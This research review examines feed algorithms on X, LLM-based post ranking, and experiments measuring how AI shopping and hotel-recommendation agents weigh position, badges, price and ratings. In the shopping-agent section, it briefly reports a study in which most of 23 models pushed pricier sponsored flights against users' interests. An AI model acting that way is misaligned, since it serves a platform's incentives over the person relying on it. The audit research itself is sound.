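The timeline based on what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the algorithm's timeline. However, it was also more one-sided, because almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

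A variant avoided much of this problem. When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. Hostile tweets became much less common, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. With only three possible scores, ties were common, so the rule applied often.

The pool contained only twenty tweets, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Twitter could have searched millions of tweets for civil posts from the other side, which the participants might have welcomed. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey. Because the study covers a single moment, it cannot show how writers would adapt to a feed that stopped rewarding anger.

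### Later experiments on X

In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, four to five times as many likes, reposts and comments as those in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

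Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. This qualifies the finding by Milli and colleagues that individual tweets worsened readers' opinion of the other side. Those reactions may fade, or seven weeks may be too short for them to add up.

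Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. People had begun to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that those already using it kept following such accounts after it was switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so unmeasured differences between them may also partly explain the result. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline for other audits if the algorithm has influenced whom the user follows. After the algorithm was switched on, even users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds, as Milli and colleagues did, may therefore understate how much an algorithm has changed what people see.

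This doesn't establish that X set out to promote conservatives, because the same pattern would appear if conservative activists simply drew more engagement in 2023. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also found lopsided partisan exposure, in 323 experiments with test accounts. Such experiments can reveal a skew in what a feed shows, but not whether it matches what users want, because test accounts have no wishes.

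In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured users' wishes more generally. They asked 715 US users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values with three other rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

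| Each person's stated values compared with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | About the same | About the same |
| Values that the algorithm promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04).

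Replies are a possible explanation. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not, presumably because people often reply in order to object. A system that counts these replies as interest will show users more such posts, and they may object again. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis, and their evidence is thin, consisting of 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, of which 6.8% were replies. They also cite the 2023 weights, under which a reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a like. If the ratio of ten in the August 2026 code is accurate, the loop should be weaker now, although an extra reply weight of 15 was also added in 2026 for original posts by people who follow each other.

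### Which answer to believe

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, because a person completing a survey may describe the reader they would like to be, or say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Engagement data records actual behaviour, and it is plentiful. Few users answer surveys or press "show less", so their stated preferences are harder to predict.

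The opposing view is that much engagement is hardly a choice. People slow down to look at a car crash without wanting to see more of them. Quick, automatic reactions are more prone to bias than considered ones, so a system that learns from scrolling and lingering may learn the bias. A like or a click also reveals a preference only among the posts the algorithm selected.

The results of Milli and colleagues fit neither view perfectly. If participants had answered mainly to look good, one would expect them to claim an interest in hearing the other political side. They said the opposite, which suggests that their answers were reasonably frank. But their preference for their own side also counts against the idea that considered answers are free of bias. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement increased exposure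 to people's own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may, on reflection, endorse favouring their own political side.

Platforms can use both engagement and what users say they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can help to keep users. They also cite an experiment that moved hostile posts down Twitter feeds without reducing likes or shares. What users say they want may therefore conflict less with what keeps them on a site than with what they click on. But neither measure accounts for other people's interests. A user may sincerely want posts that insult others, and a feed that supplied them would score well on both measures.

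### Three records from one news app

Arguments about clicks and stated preferences also tend to assume that the ranking led to the click. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a mobile news app and kept separate records of what users said they wanted, what the app recommended and what they opened. The data cover January to June 2026 and include 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

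For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, which is only 15 percentage points above the 62% found when stated interests were shuffled between users. Park also compared each person's stated interests with their top three clicked categories, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. Agreement was much lower on this measure, with a median of 0.2. Someone who asks for politics, sport and health but mostly opens politics, crime and weather would score 0.2, because one of the five categories is in both lists.

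Only 11.3% of the clicks Park could compare were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. Almost two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections of the app. A model trained on every click in this app would partly learn which stories the app had displayed prominently, a version of the position effect.

Clicks were also less varied than recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks, so users seem to have ignored most of the range on offer. Part of this gap arises only because people click far fewer articles than the app recommends, and a few clicks cannot cover many subjects. Park therefore drew equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for each user. Among 251 users with enough data, the largest category's share was still 7 percentage points higher for clicks.

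Two gaps in the data limit these comparisons. A click shows only that someone opened an article, not that they read it. The app also kept only the latest version of each profile, and some users may have edited their stated interests to match what they had been reading.

### Language models that rank posts

A language model can rank posts without any record of engagement. X has said that its Grok model will take over its ranking, and the social network Bluesky has launched a tool, built on Anthropic's Claude, that assembles a feed from a user's description. Using a description seems to allow ranking directly by stated preference, but it is unclear which posts the model ranks higher when the description leaves room for judgement.

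In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash (all since superseded) pools of 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each model to pick the top ten. One of the six prompts simply said "Rank these posts"; the others asked for posts that were popular, engaging, informative, controversial or interesting to a general audience. The models saw only the text of each post, with no authors or like counts. They picked 54,000 posts, in 5,400 lists of ten. The paper's figure of 540,000 simulated selections is the number of posts in the pools.

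All three models favoured polarising posts. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the selected posts scored 0.23 higher than the pool when the prompt was for controversial posts, 0.21 higher when it gave no goal, and 0.15 higher when it was for informative posts. The prompt had more effect on the selection of toxic posts. The models favoured or at least did not avoid them when prompted for engaging posts, and avoided them when prompted for informative ones.

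It is less clear that the models favoured posts because they were polarising. They also strongly favoured posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, and the polarisation score may largely measure whether a post is about those issues. The average score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, close to the share of posts about news and social issues on each site (45%, 78% and 82%). A model that favoured news over daily life would then appear to favour polarising posts. Comparing posts within a single topic would help to separate the two effects. Polarisation was the feature most strongly linked to selection, but it explained only about 5.5% of the variation on average.

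On X, the models also selected a higher proportion of left-leaning authors than the pool contained. In the pool, 18% of authors leaned left and 43% leaned right. Pagan and colleagues inferred these leanings with other language models, which could not classify 37% of authors. The ranking models were not given the name of each post's author, so they must have responded to the post's subject or wording. Withholding authors' names therefore does not prevent the skew. Gauthier and colleagues found the opposite skew in X's own feed.

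### When topic and party pull apart

Personalised rankings are also hard to interpret. Suppose someone has watched several conservative videos about immigration, and a language model ranks another one first. The model may have matched the topic, the politics or both. It is hard to tell which from real viewing histories, because topic and politics rarely vary separately in them.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) first used real YouTube viewing records from 97 US adults in 2021 and 2022, divided into 9,848 short sessions. Three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, reordered the 30 videos that YouTube had suggested beside each video watched. When prompted only to match the viewer's history well, the models produced an order that was more relevant than YouTube's but politically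 narrower. For viewers who had already watched conspiratorial or extreme videos, two of the models also moved more such material up the list, but the third, which refuses most openly partisan requests, did not.

Adding an instruction to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material reduced the problem on all three models. The lists were less relevant than with the first prompt but still more relevant than YouTube's own. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers used a language model to identify conspiratorial or extreme videos, and human reviewers disagreed with 38% of the ones it flagged.

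Ghasemian and colleagues then constructed artificial cases in which topic and partisanship varied independently. The models did not consistently prioritise one over the other. On abortion and immigration, they mostly matched the topic. On elections, where the topic gave a weaker signal, they mostly matched the viewer's politics. An auditor who fitted a single weight for partisanship across all three issues would overestimate it for abortion and immigration and underestimate it for elections. The auditor could also ask the model to explain its ranking, but its stated reasons may not match its choices.

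### What the Digital Services Act opens up

The Digital Services Act sets a minimum level of disclosure for platforms operating in the European Union. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the most significant criteria behind their recommendations, the reasons for those criteria's relative importance, and any options users have to change them. It does not require platforms to disclose numerical weights or the training target, so X's August release went beyond it in that respect. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. This gives auditors a second feed for comparison, although it need not be chronological.

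Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who meet certain conditions use publicly accessible data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request data that platforms keep private. Examples in the rules include individual users' exposure and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of platforms' own experiments.

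Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or public health. A national regulator decides on the request, and the platform can ask for changes if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

Such data could fill some of the gaps in the work on X. Exposure histories would show how an algorithm had influenced whom people follow before a study began, and a platform's past experiments might show what happened when it gave survey answers more weight over several months. But the law does not entitle researchers to run new experiments on a platform, so they would need the company to have already tried the ranking they want to study.

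## AI shopping agents: a randomised test in a mock store

Outsiders can experiment on a live site without the operator's help, but it takes a lot of work. Farronato and colleagues had to recruit more than 1,500 Amazon shoppers and alter the search results in their browsers. An AI shopping agent is easier to audit because researchers can build a shop, randomise what it displays and record what the agent buys. Such agents already have a large potential market. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), ChatGPT offers shopping features to more than 700 million weekly users, and Amazon reports that 250 million customers have used its assistant Rufus.

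For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock store called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) and ran their main experiments in August and September 2025. Three of the researchers are academics at Columbia and Yale, and the other two work for MyCustomAI, which Columbia Business School describes as a specialist in bespoke AI models.

The store shows eight products on one page, in two rows of four. The products come from Amazon and cover eight categories: toothpaste, toilet paper, staplers, mousepads, office lamps, phone covers, fitness watches and washing machines. The agent is a language model that can read images. It receives a screenshot of the page and a prompt asking it to help someone find, for example, a good mousepad. The prompt adds that the shopper has no particular requirements, so the model should judge what would work well for a typical person.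 The model explains its reasoning and puts one product in the basket.

### Tests with one right answer

Before measuring any trade-offs, the team checked whether seven models could make easy choices. In one group of tests, the eight listings were identical except for their prices, so the cheapest was the right answer. In another, only the ratings differed. An agent picking at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

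| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | Widely varying prices | One item rated 0.1 higher | Widely varying ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 57.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 28.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 71.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
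| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are failure rates. Allouah and colleagues summarise them by saying that newer models succeed "with flying colors", which is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash but overstates how well the others did. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product four times as often as its predecessor did.

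The models did better when the shopper's request determined which product was right. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to stay within a requested budget, and it did so 4.0% of the time. When asked for a particular colour, the three Claude models failed between 3.8% and 13.5% of the time, and the others never did. No model bought the wrong brand.

The team also read the explanations that accompanied the failures. Some models described all the products as identical. Others identified the best one but bought another without giving a reason, or dismissed a low price as a "display error". A 1% discount is too small to be suspicious, though caution about a surprisingly cheap product can be sensible.

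More recent tests use harder tasks. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) covers 6,156 shopping runs with nine models, and only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment with eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost. In ACES, by contrast, everything the agent needed was already on the screen.

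### Randomising the whole page

Most real choices have no single right answer, because the cheaper product often has a lower rating. To measure how the agents handled such trade-offs, the team ran a choice experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 purchases.

Before each purchase, the software shuffled the eight products and changed their details. It multiplied every price by a random factor, which was between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time. It moved each rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars, so a rating of 4.5 could become anything from 4.1 to 4.9. Review counts varied more and could easily halve or double. Between one and four products received a "Sponsored" badge. One of the rest received an "Overall Pick" badge, which signals the platform's endorsement, and another carried a notice that only a few were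 left.

The team then fitted a conditional logit with this utility for each product:

U = position + badges + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(reviews) + θ + ε

Each product has its own constant θ, which captures the effect of everything the experiment did not vary, such as brand, picture and description. The random part is ε. Because the model uses the logarithm of price, a 10% rise has the same effect for toothpaste as for a washing machine.

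| Weight | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Scarcity notice | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
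| Rating | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

The row weight compares the top row with the bottom row, and each column weight compares one column with the fourth. All three models favoured products that were cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed.

### What the top row is worth

The weights become easier to interpret as trade-offs. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to its utility. Multiplying its price by λ takes away 1.623 × ln(λ). The two cancel when:

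ln(λ) = 1.224 / 1.623 = 0.754, so λ = exp(0.754) = 2.13

A seller in the top row could therefore charge slightly more than double and be as likely to make the sale as in the bottom row at the original price. Ratings enter the model linearly, so the top row is equivalent to 1.224 / 4.913 = 0.25 extra stars. For reviews, exp(1.224 / 0.415) is about 19, so the top row offsets a rival having 19 times as many reviews.

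| The top row is worth as much as | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price increase it offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Extra rating | 0.25 stars | 0.13 stars | 0.06 stars |
| Multiple of reviews | 19 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same price weight and fairly similar row weights, so their price increases in the table are close. But GPT-4.1 gives ratings and reviews much more weight than Claude Sonnet 4 does, so a product in the bottom row needs only half as much extra rating to make up for its position. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a small row weight and the largest price weight, so a modest discount cancels its preference for the top row.

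For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star adds 0.83 to a product's utility, enough to offset a 67% price increase. The same rating gain offsets a 35% increase for Claude Sonnet 4 and a 28% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The larger figures are extrapolations. The team's random factors doubled a product's own price in only about one in a hundred cases, and raised its number of reviews 19-fold in about one in 600. Estimates for changes that large depend on the logarithmic form of the equation, whereas a rating change of a quarter of a star is well within the range the experiment covered.

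The weights also do not carry over to the simpler tests. For eight identical products with one priced 10% lower, the fitted equation for Claude Sonnet 4 predicts that the agent will buy the cheaper one only about 14% of the time. In the actual test, the agent bought it every time. Claude Sonnet 4 evidently responds far more sharply to price when nothing else differs, perhaps because price then acts as a tiebreaker. The price weight of −1.623 describes how it chose among eight varied products, and an auditor should not expect that weight to hold when the products are nearly the same.

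### Favourite places on the page

The three models favoured different columns. If all eight products were identical, the weights imply that GPT-4.1 would make 37% of its purchases from the top left corner. Claude Sonnet 4 would buy most often from the second position in the top row (27%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the third (20%). Without any position effect, each position would get 12.5%. The top row as a whole would get 77% of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

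The best place for a product depends on which AI agent is shopping. The corner that is best for GPT-4.1 is only fourth-best for Claude Sonnet 4. A shop that sells its best places to advertisers would therefore have trouble pricing them.

The models may have favoured certain positions because they misread screenshots. To test this, the team replaced the page with a plain list of the same data, without images, like one a shop's software might send directly to an agent. The position effects persisted. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time and the last 4%, and moving a product from last place to first offset a price increase of about 118%. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place, although the team ran fewer trials with it and the estimates for it are less precise.

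The default prompt did not tell the agents that the order was random, so they may have treated the top of the page as a sign of quality. A second prompt removes most of this excuse. It told the agent not to be influenced by position and to judge products only by their description, price, ratings, reviews and tags. A third prompt added one sentence, that the user was price sensitive. Dividing the new row weights by the new price weights gives the price increase that the top row offset under each prompt:

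| Prompt (September 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 105% | 97% | 40% |
| Ignore position | 80% | 75% | 23% |
| Ignore position; the user is price sensitive | 11% | 7% | −3% |

Telling the models to ignore position reduced the position effect by less than half. Mentioning the user's interest in price reduced it much more. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, this roughly halved the row weights and made the price weights three to six times as large, so a small price difference was enough to offset the remaining effect. Much of the position effect in the default experiment may therefore come from how little the agent knew about the shopper.

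### "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick"

The badges, which the software assigned at random, also changed a product's chances of being bought. If an agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, the odds are 0.111. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplies those odds by exp(1.897), or 6.67, which gives odds of 0.741 and a probability of 42.6%. The same badge raises the probability to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9% for GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" badge lowers it to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

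On the shop page, the endorsement offset a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the plain list, the figures rose to 168%, 178% and 253%. These figures come from ratios of weights, so more consistent choices in the list format cannot alone explain the difference. The platform awards the badge and can therefore move a large share of an agent's purchases. But when the prompt said that the user was price sensitive, the badge lost nearly all its effect on the shop page.

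Advertising to agents may still be worth the money despite the penalty for "Sponsored", because on a real site payment usually buys a better place along with the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label subtracts 0.135 and the top row adds 1.224, so a seller who gets both comes out well ahead.

In ACES, the agent worked only for the shopper, but agents may also treat advertisements differently when someone else gives them a reason to. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on flight bookings in which the user's interests conflicted with the platform's incentives. Fifteen of the 23 favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

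### A model update changes the bestsellers

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team repeated part of the experiment with the same products, shuffling only their positions. Row position had almost no effect on the Preview version's choices, with a weight of −0.071 on the top row. In the new version, the weight rose to 0.586, so products in the top row were more likely to be chosen.

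The agent's purchases changed more sharply, although no seller had altered a price or a description. The Fitbit Versa's share of fitness watch purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and a different lamp and a different toilet paper became the bestsellers in their categories.

Results can also change while a model's version name stays the same. Between August and September, the top-row weight of Gemini 2.5 Flash almost doubled, from 0.344 to 0.659, so the price increase that a top-row position could offset rose from 17% to 40%. The weights of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed. An audit of an AI agent therefore needs to record the date as well as the model name, and a regulator that relied on a single test could soon be using outdated figures.

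### When the seller has an agent too

Sellers will probably adapt to these buyers. The team picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to write a better title for it. They gave this seller's agent a screenshot of the page, the product's real features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent features. The buying agents then made 200 purchases with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same shuffled layouts for both.

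On average, the new titles raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was buying, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the gain came from a few combinations of product and buyer. There was no statistically significant change in three quarters of the 24 combinations, but in the rest the share rose by 9 to 24 points.

The largest gain with GPT-4.1 was for a mousepad whose original title included "Leather Desk Pad Protector". The new title moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front and added the word "Large". GPT-4.1's purchases of the product rose by 21.8 points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 5.3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by a statistically insignificant 2.0.

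A clearer title can help any buyer recognise a suitable product, so these gains do not necessarily mean that the agents were fooled. But the product had not changed, and its extra sales came from its competitors. If every seller rewrote its titles, much of the advantage might cancel out. The test also does not show which words made the difference. Other researchers have studied this by estimating the monetary value of sellers' claims one at a time.

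### How far the results extend

The agents in ACES had an unusually simple job. According to Allouah and colleagues, the agents did not read reviews, scroll through further pages, go back and forth between products, or take account of the individual shopper. The team also left out reasoning models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, arguing that shoppers want quick answers.

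Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly when reasoning effort was low. ACES may therefore overestimate position effects for agents that reason more.

Wadi and Ma also compare the agents with people, which ACES does not. Like human shoppers, the agents were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the effect was smaller for the agents. They also searched more extensively than people and tended to neglect the middle of the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) likewise found low position bias in most language models and more in humans.

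Agents may be more easily swayed than people by what a listing displays. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models, and found the models far more sensitive to these changes than people were. Their paper, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, describes the agents as strongly biased choosers even though they lack the mental limits behind human biases.

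The ACES figures are not directly comparable with earlier estimates for people, because the price sensitivities behind them differ. In the choice model by Farronato and colleagues, moving an Amazon product from ninth to fourth place was worth only about $1.30, on products that cost about $21. That model assumed that a 1% price rise cuts a product's sales by about 5%, while the agents' price weights imply a fall of about 2%. This difference alone explains part of the gap in price-equivalents.

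Newer models have since replaced all three models in the main experiment. A poster for a later version of the study, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports the same general pattern, with position effects that differ between models, a penalty for the "Sponsored" label and a large benefit from the platform's endorsement.

Other experiments from 2026 show how much the size of the position effect depends on the model and the task:

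- *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose software tools, and found that GPT-5.4-mini strongly favoured the first option while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Both avoided options labelled "Sponsored".
- *Whose hotel does the AI recommend* (2026) found small effects in most models, but an advantage of about 26 percentage points for the first hotel with Gemini 2.0 Flash.
- In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which compared products in pairs, agents chose the first one in 56.3% of trials.

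### Tests outside the mock store

Tests on real catalogues and deployed assistants are more realistic but reveal less about causes, because the researchers do not control the prices or the ranking. Broderick (2026), in *Think AI found the best deal*, reports a ProductRise study suggesting that Google's AI Mode may not always show the lowest-priced products. This alone does not show what AI Mode optimises for, because a system that considered delivery time or ratings would also sometimes pass over the cheapest product, as would one that favoured advertisers.

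Evidence on whether agents concentrate their purchases on the same products is mixed. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026) reports that three Claude models made 1,980 picks from the same 20 products and never agreed on the top product. *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a product chosen by one agent was also chosen by at least one other 73% of the time. These findings are compatible, since agents can recommend overlapping sets of products and still differ on the favourite. The 73% figure also depends on how many agents took part, because each additional agent is another chance of a match.

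Many deployed assistants recommend products and leave the purchase to the user, which introduces another effect that ACES could not capture. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that an assistant can correctly rank the best product first and still lead the user to make a harmful choice, because of the alternative displayed beside it. An auditor who checked only which product came first would miss this distortion, which disappears when the agent makes the purchase.

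### A simulation of joint exploitation

If an agent gives weight to position and wording, the platform can profit from the first and sellers from the second. Affonso's simulation examines what happens when both learn to do so. It contains no language model. A formula plays the part of the agent, and gives each product this utility:

U = α × quality − β × price + bias

The bias term adds points for a high position, a platform badge, a manipulative description and the presence of a decoy (an unattractive option that makes another look better). The platform decides how much weight to give sellers' bids relative to quality in its ranking, and which products get badges and decoys. Six sellers of different quality decide how much to bid and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. All of them learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso measures consumer surplus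 as the quality of the purchased product minus its price, and averages the results over 100 runs.

| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

On its own, manipulation by sellers helped consumers, because better sellers earned higher margins and could afford more of it. If the two effects added up, the combined loss would be 17.4%. The actual loss was more than twice that, because ranking by bids let low-quality sellers buy the positions where manipulation worked best. The lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

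Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion". Competition law usually targets agreements between firms, or at least firms that respond to one another's behaviour, but the simulated firms neither make agreements nor respond to one another. He argues that regulators should concentrate on the platform's ranking. Sellers' manipulation still helped consumers when the bid weight was fixed at 0.67 or lower, but did them great harm at 1.0.

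The mechanism is plausible, and Trivago's ranking shows that its first part, ranking influenced by payments, exists. But the percentages depend on parameters that Affonso chose. He based them on published measurements, including the 77% of purchases that Claude Sonnet 4 made from the top half of the page in ACES. He describes the other two models as similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's weights imply only 59%. Position bias alone accounts for a loss of 29.4% in the simulation, so a weaker bias would probably mean much less harm.

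Some of the result also follows from the structure of the formula. It multiplies the effect of manipulation by the visibility of the product's position, which builds in an interaction between what the platform does and what sellers do. The agent must also buy something and cannot go to another shop, so a platform with a bad ranking never loses a sale. Affonso reports 82 variations of the simulation, in which the harm disappeared only when he removed the agent's biases. The result therefore holds under many changes to the model, but these variations are not evidence from a real market.

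Affonso tested no bid weight between 0.67 and 1.0, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range, including at weights where quality still counts. His results therefore don't establish his claim that the harm appears suddenly, and only when the platform abandons quality entirely.

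## AI hotel recommendations: ratings, reviews and list position in dollars

The products in ACES were real, so each had a brand, picture and description that the researchers did not vary. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend* avoids this complication by using invented hotels. The researchers had twelve language models choose between the hotels, then estimated what each attribute, including position in the list, was worth in dollars a night.

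### Five invented hotels at a time

Each model received a traveller's request and five short hotel descriptions, and had to name one hotel and give a reason. The request came from a person on a business trip, a family of four on a budget, or a couple who cared about sustainability. The researchers also worded the rest of the prompt in nine ways, in case the results depended on the phrasing.

All the hotels had four stars and were near the city centre. Seven other attributes varied:

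| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Guest rating | 3.9, 4.3 or 4.7 out of 5 |
| Number of reviews | 45, 420 or 2,100 |
| Most recent review | 3 days or 11 months ago |
| Price per night | $129, $189 or $249 |
| Ownership | International chain or independent |
| Management responds to reviews | Stated or not mentioned |
| Eco-certification | Stated or not mentioned |

Software drew each value at random, independently of the others, and shuffled the order of the hotels. An expensive hotel was therefore as likely to have a low rating as a cheap one, which is rarely true of real listings. The hotels' names came from a pool of 40 names that the researchers considered neutral, such as Hotel Arden.

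All twelve models received the same 3,024 lists. Four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Phi-3-mini and Mixtral 8x7B. The other eight were GPT-4o-mini, three versions of Gemini and four of Claude.

The researchers fixed twelve predictions and their analysis method before collecting the main data. They also recorded a cryptographic hash of the plan, which would change if anyone edited the file. However, a hash proves the date of a plan only if someone else received it at the time, and the paper does not mention a public registry.

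### From choices to percentage points

The experiment's main measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a hotel's probability of being chosen when one attribute changes level. Because the experiment randomises the attributes, hotels rated 4.7 and hotels rated 3.9 are alike on average in everything else. The AMCE of a 4.7 rating is therefore roughly the share of 4.7-rated hotels that the models chose minus the share of 3.9-rated hotels they chose.

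The researchers used a regression, which gives nearly the same answer and corrects for small imbalances that arise by chance:

chosen = constant + rating effect + price effect + … + position effect + error

The variable "chosen" equals 1 for the hotel the model recommended and 0 for the other four. Each effect is relative to a baseline, such as a 3.9 rating or a price of $129. The margins of error account for the fact that choosing one hotel rules out the others in its list.

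Compared with a rating of 3.9, a rating of 4.3 raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by an estimated 10.1 percentage points, and a rating of 4.7 raised it by 31.6. A model picks one of five hotels, so the average hotel has a 20% chance. About a third of the hotels have each rating, so the estimates imply that the models chose hotels rated 3.9 about 6% of the time, those rated 4.3 about 16% and those rated 4.7 about 38%.

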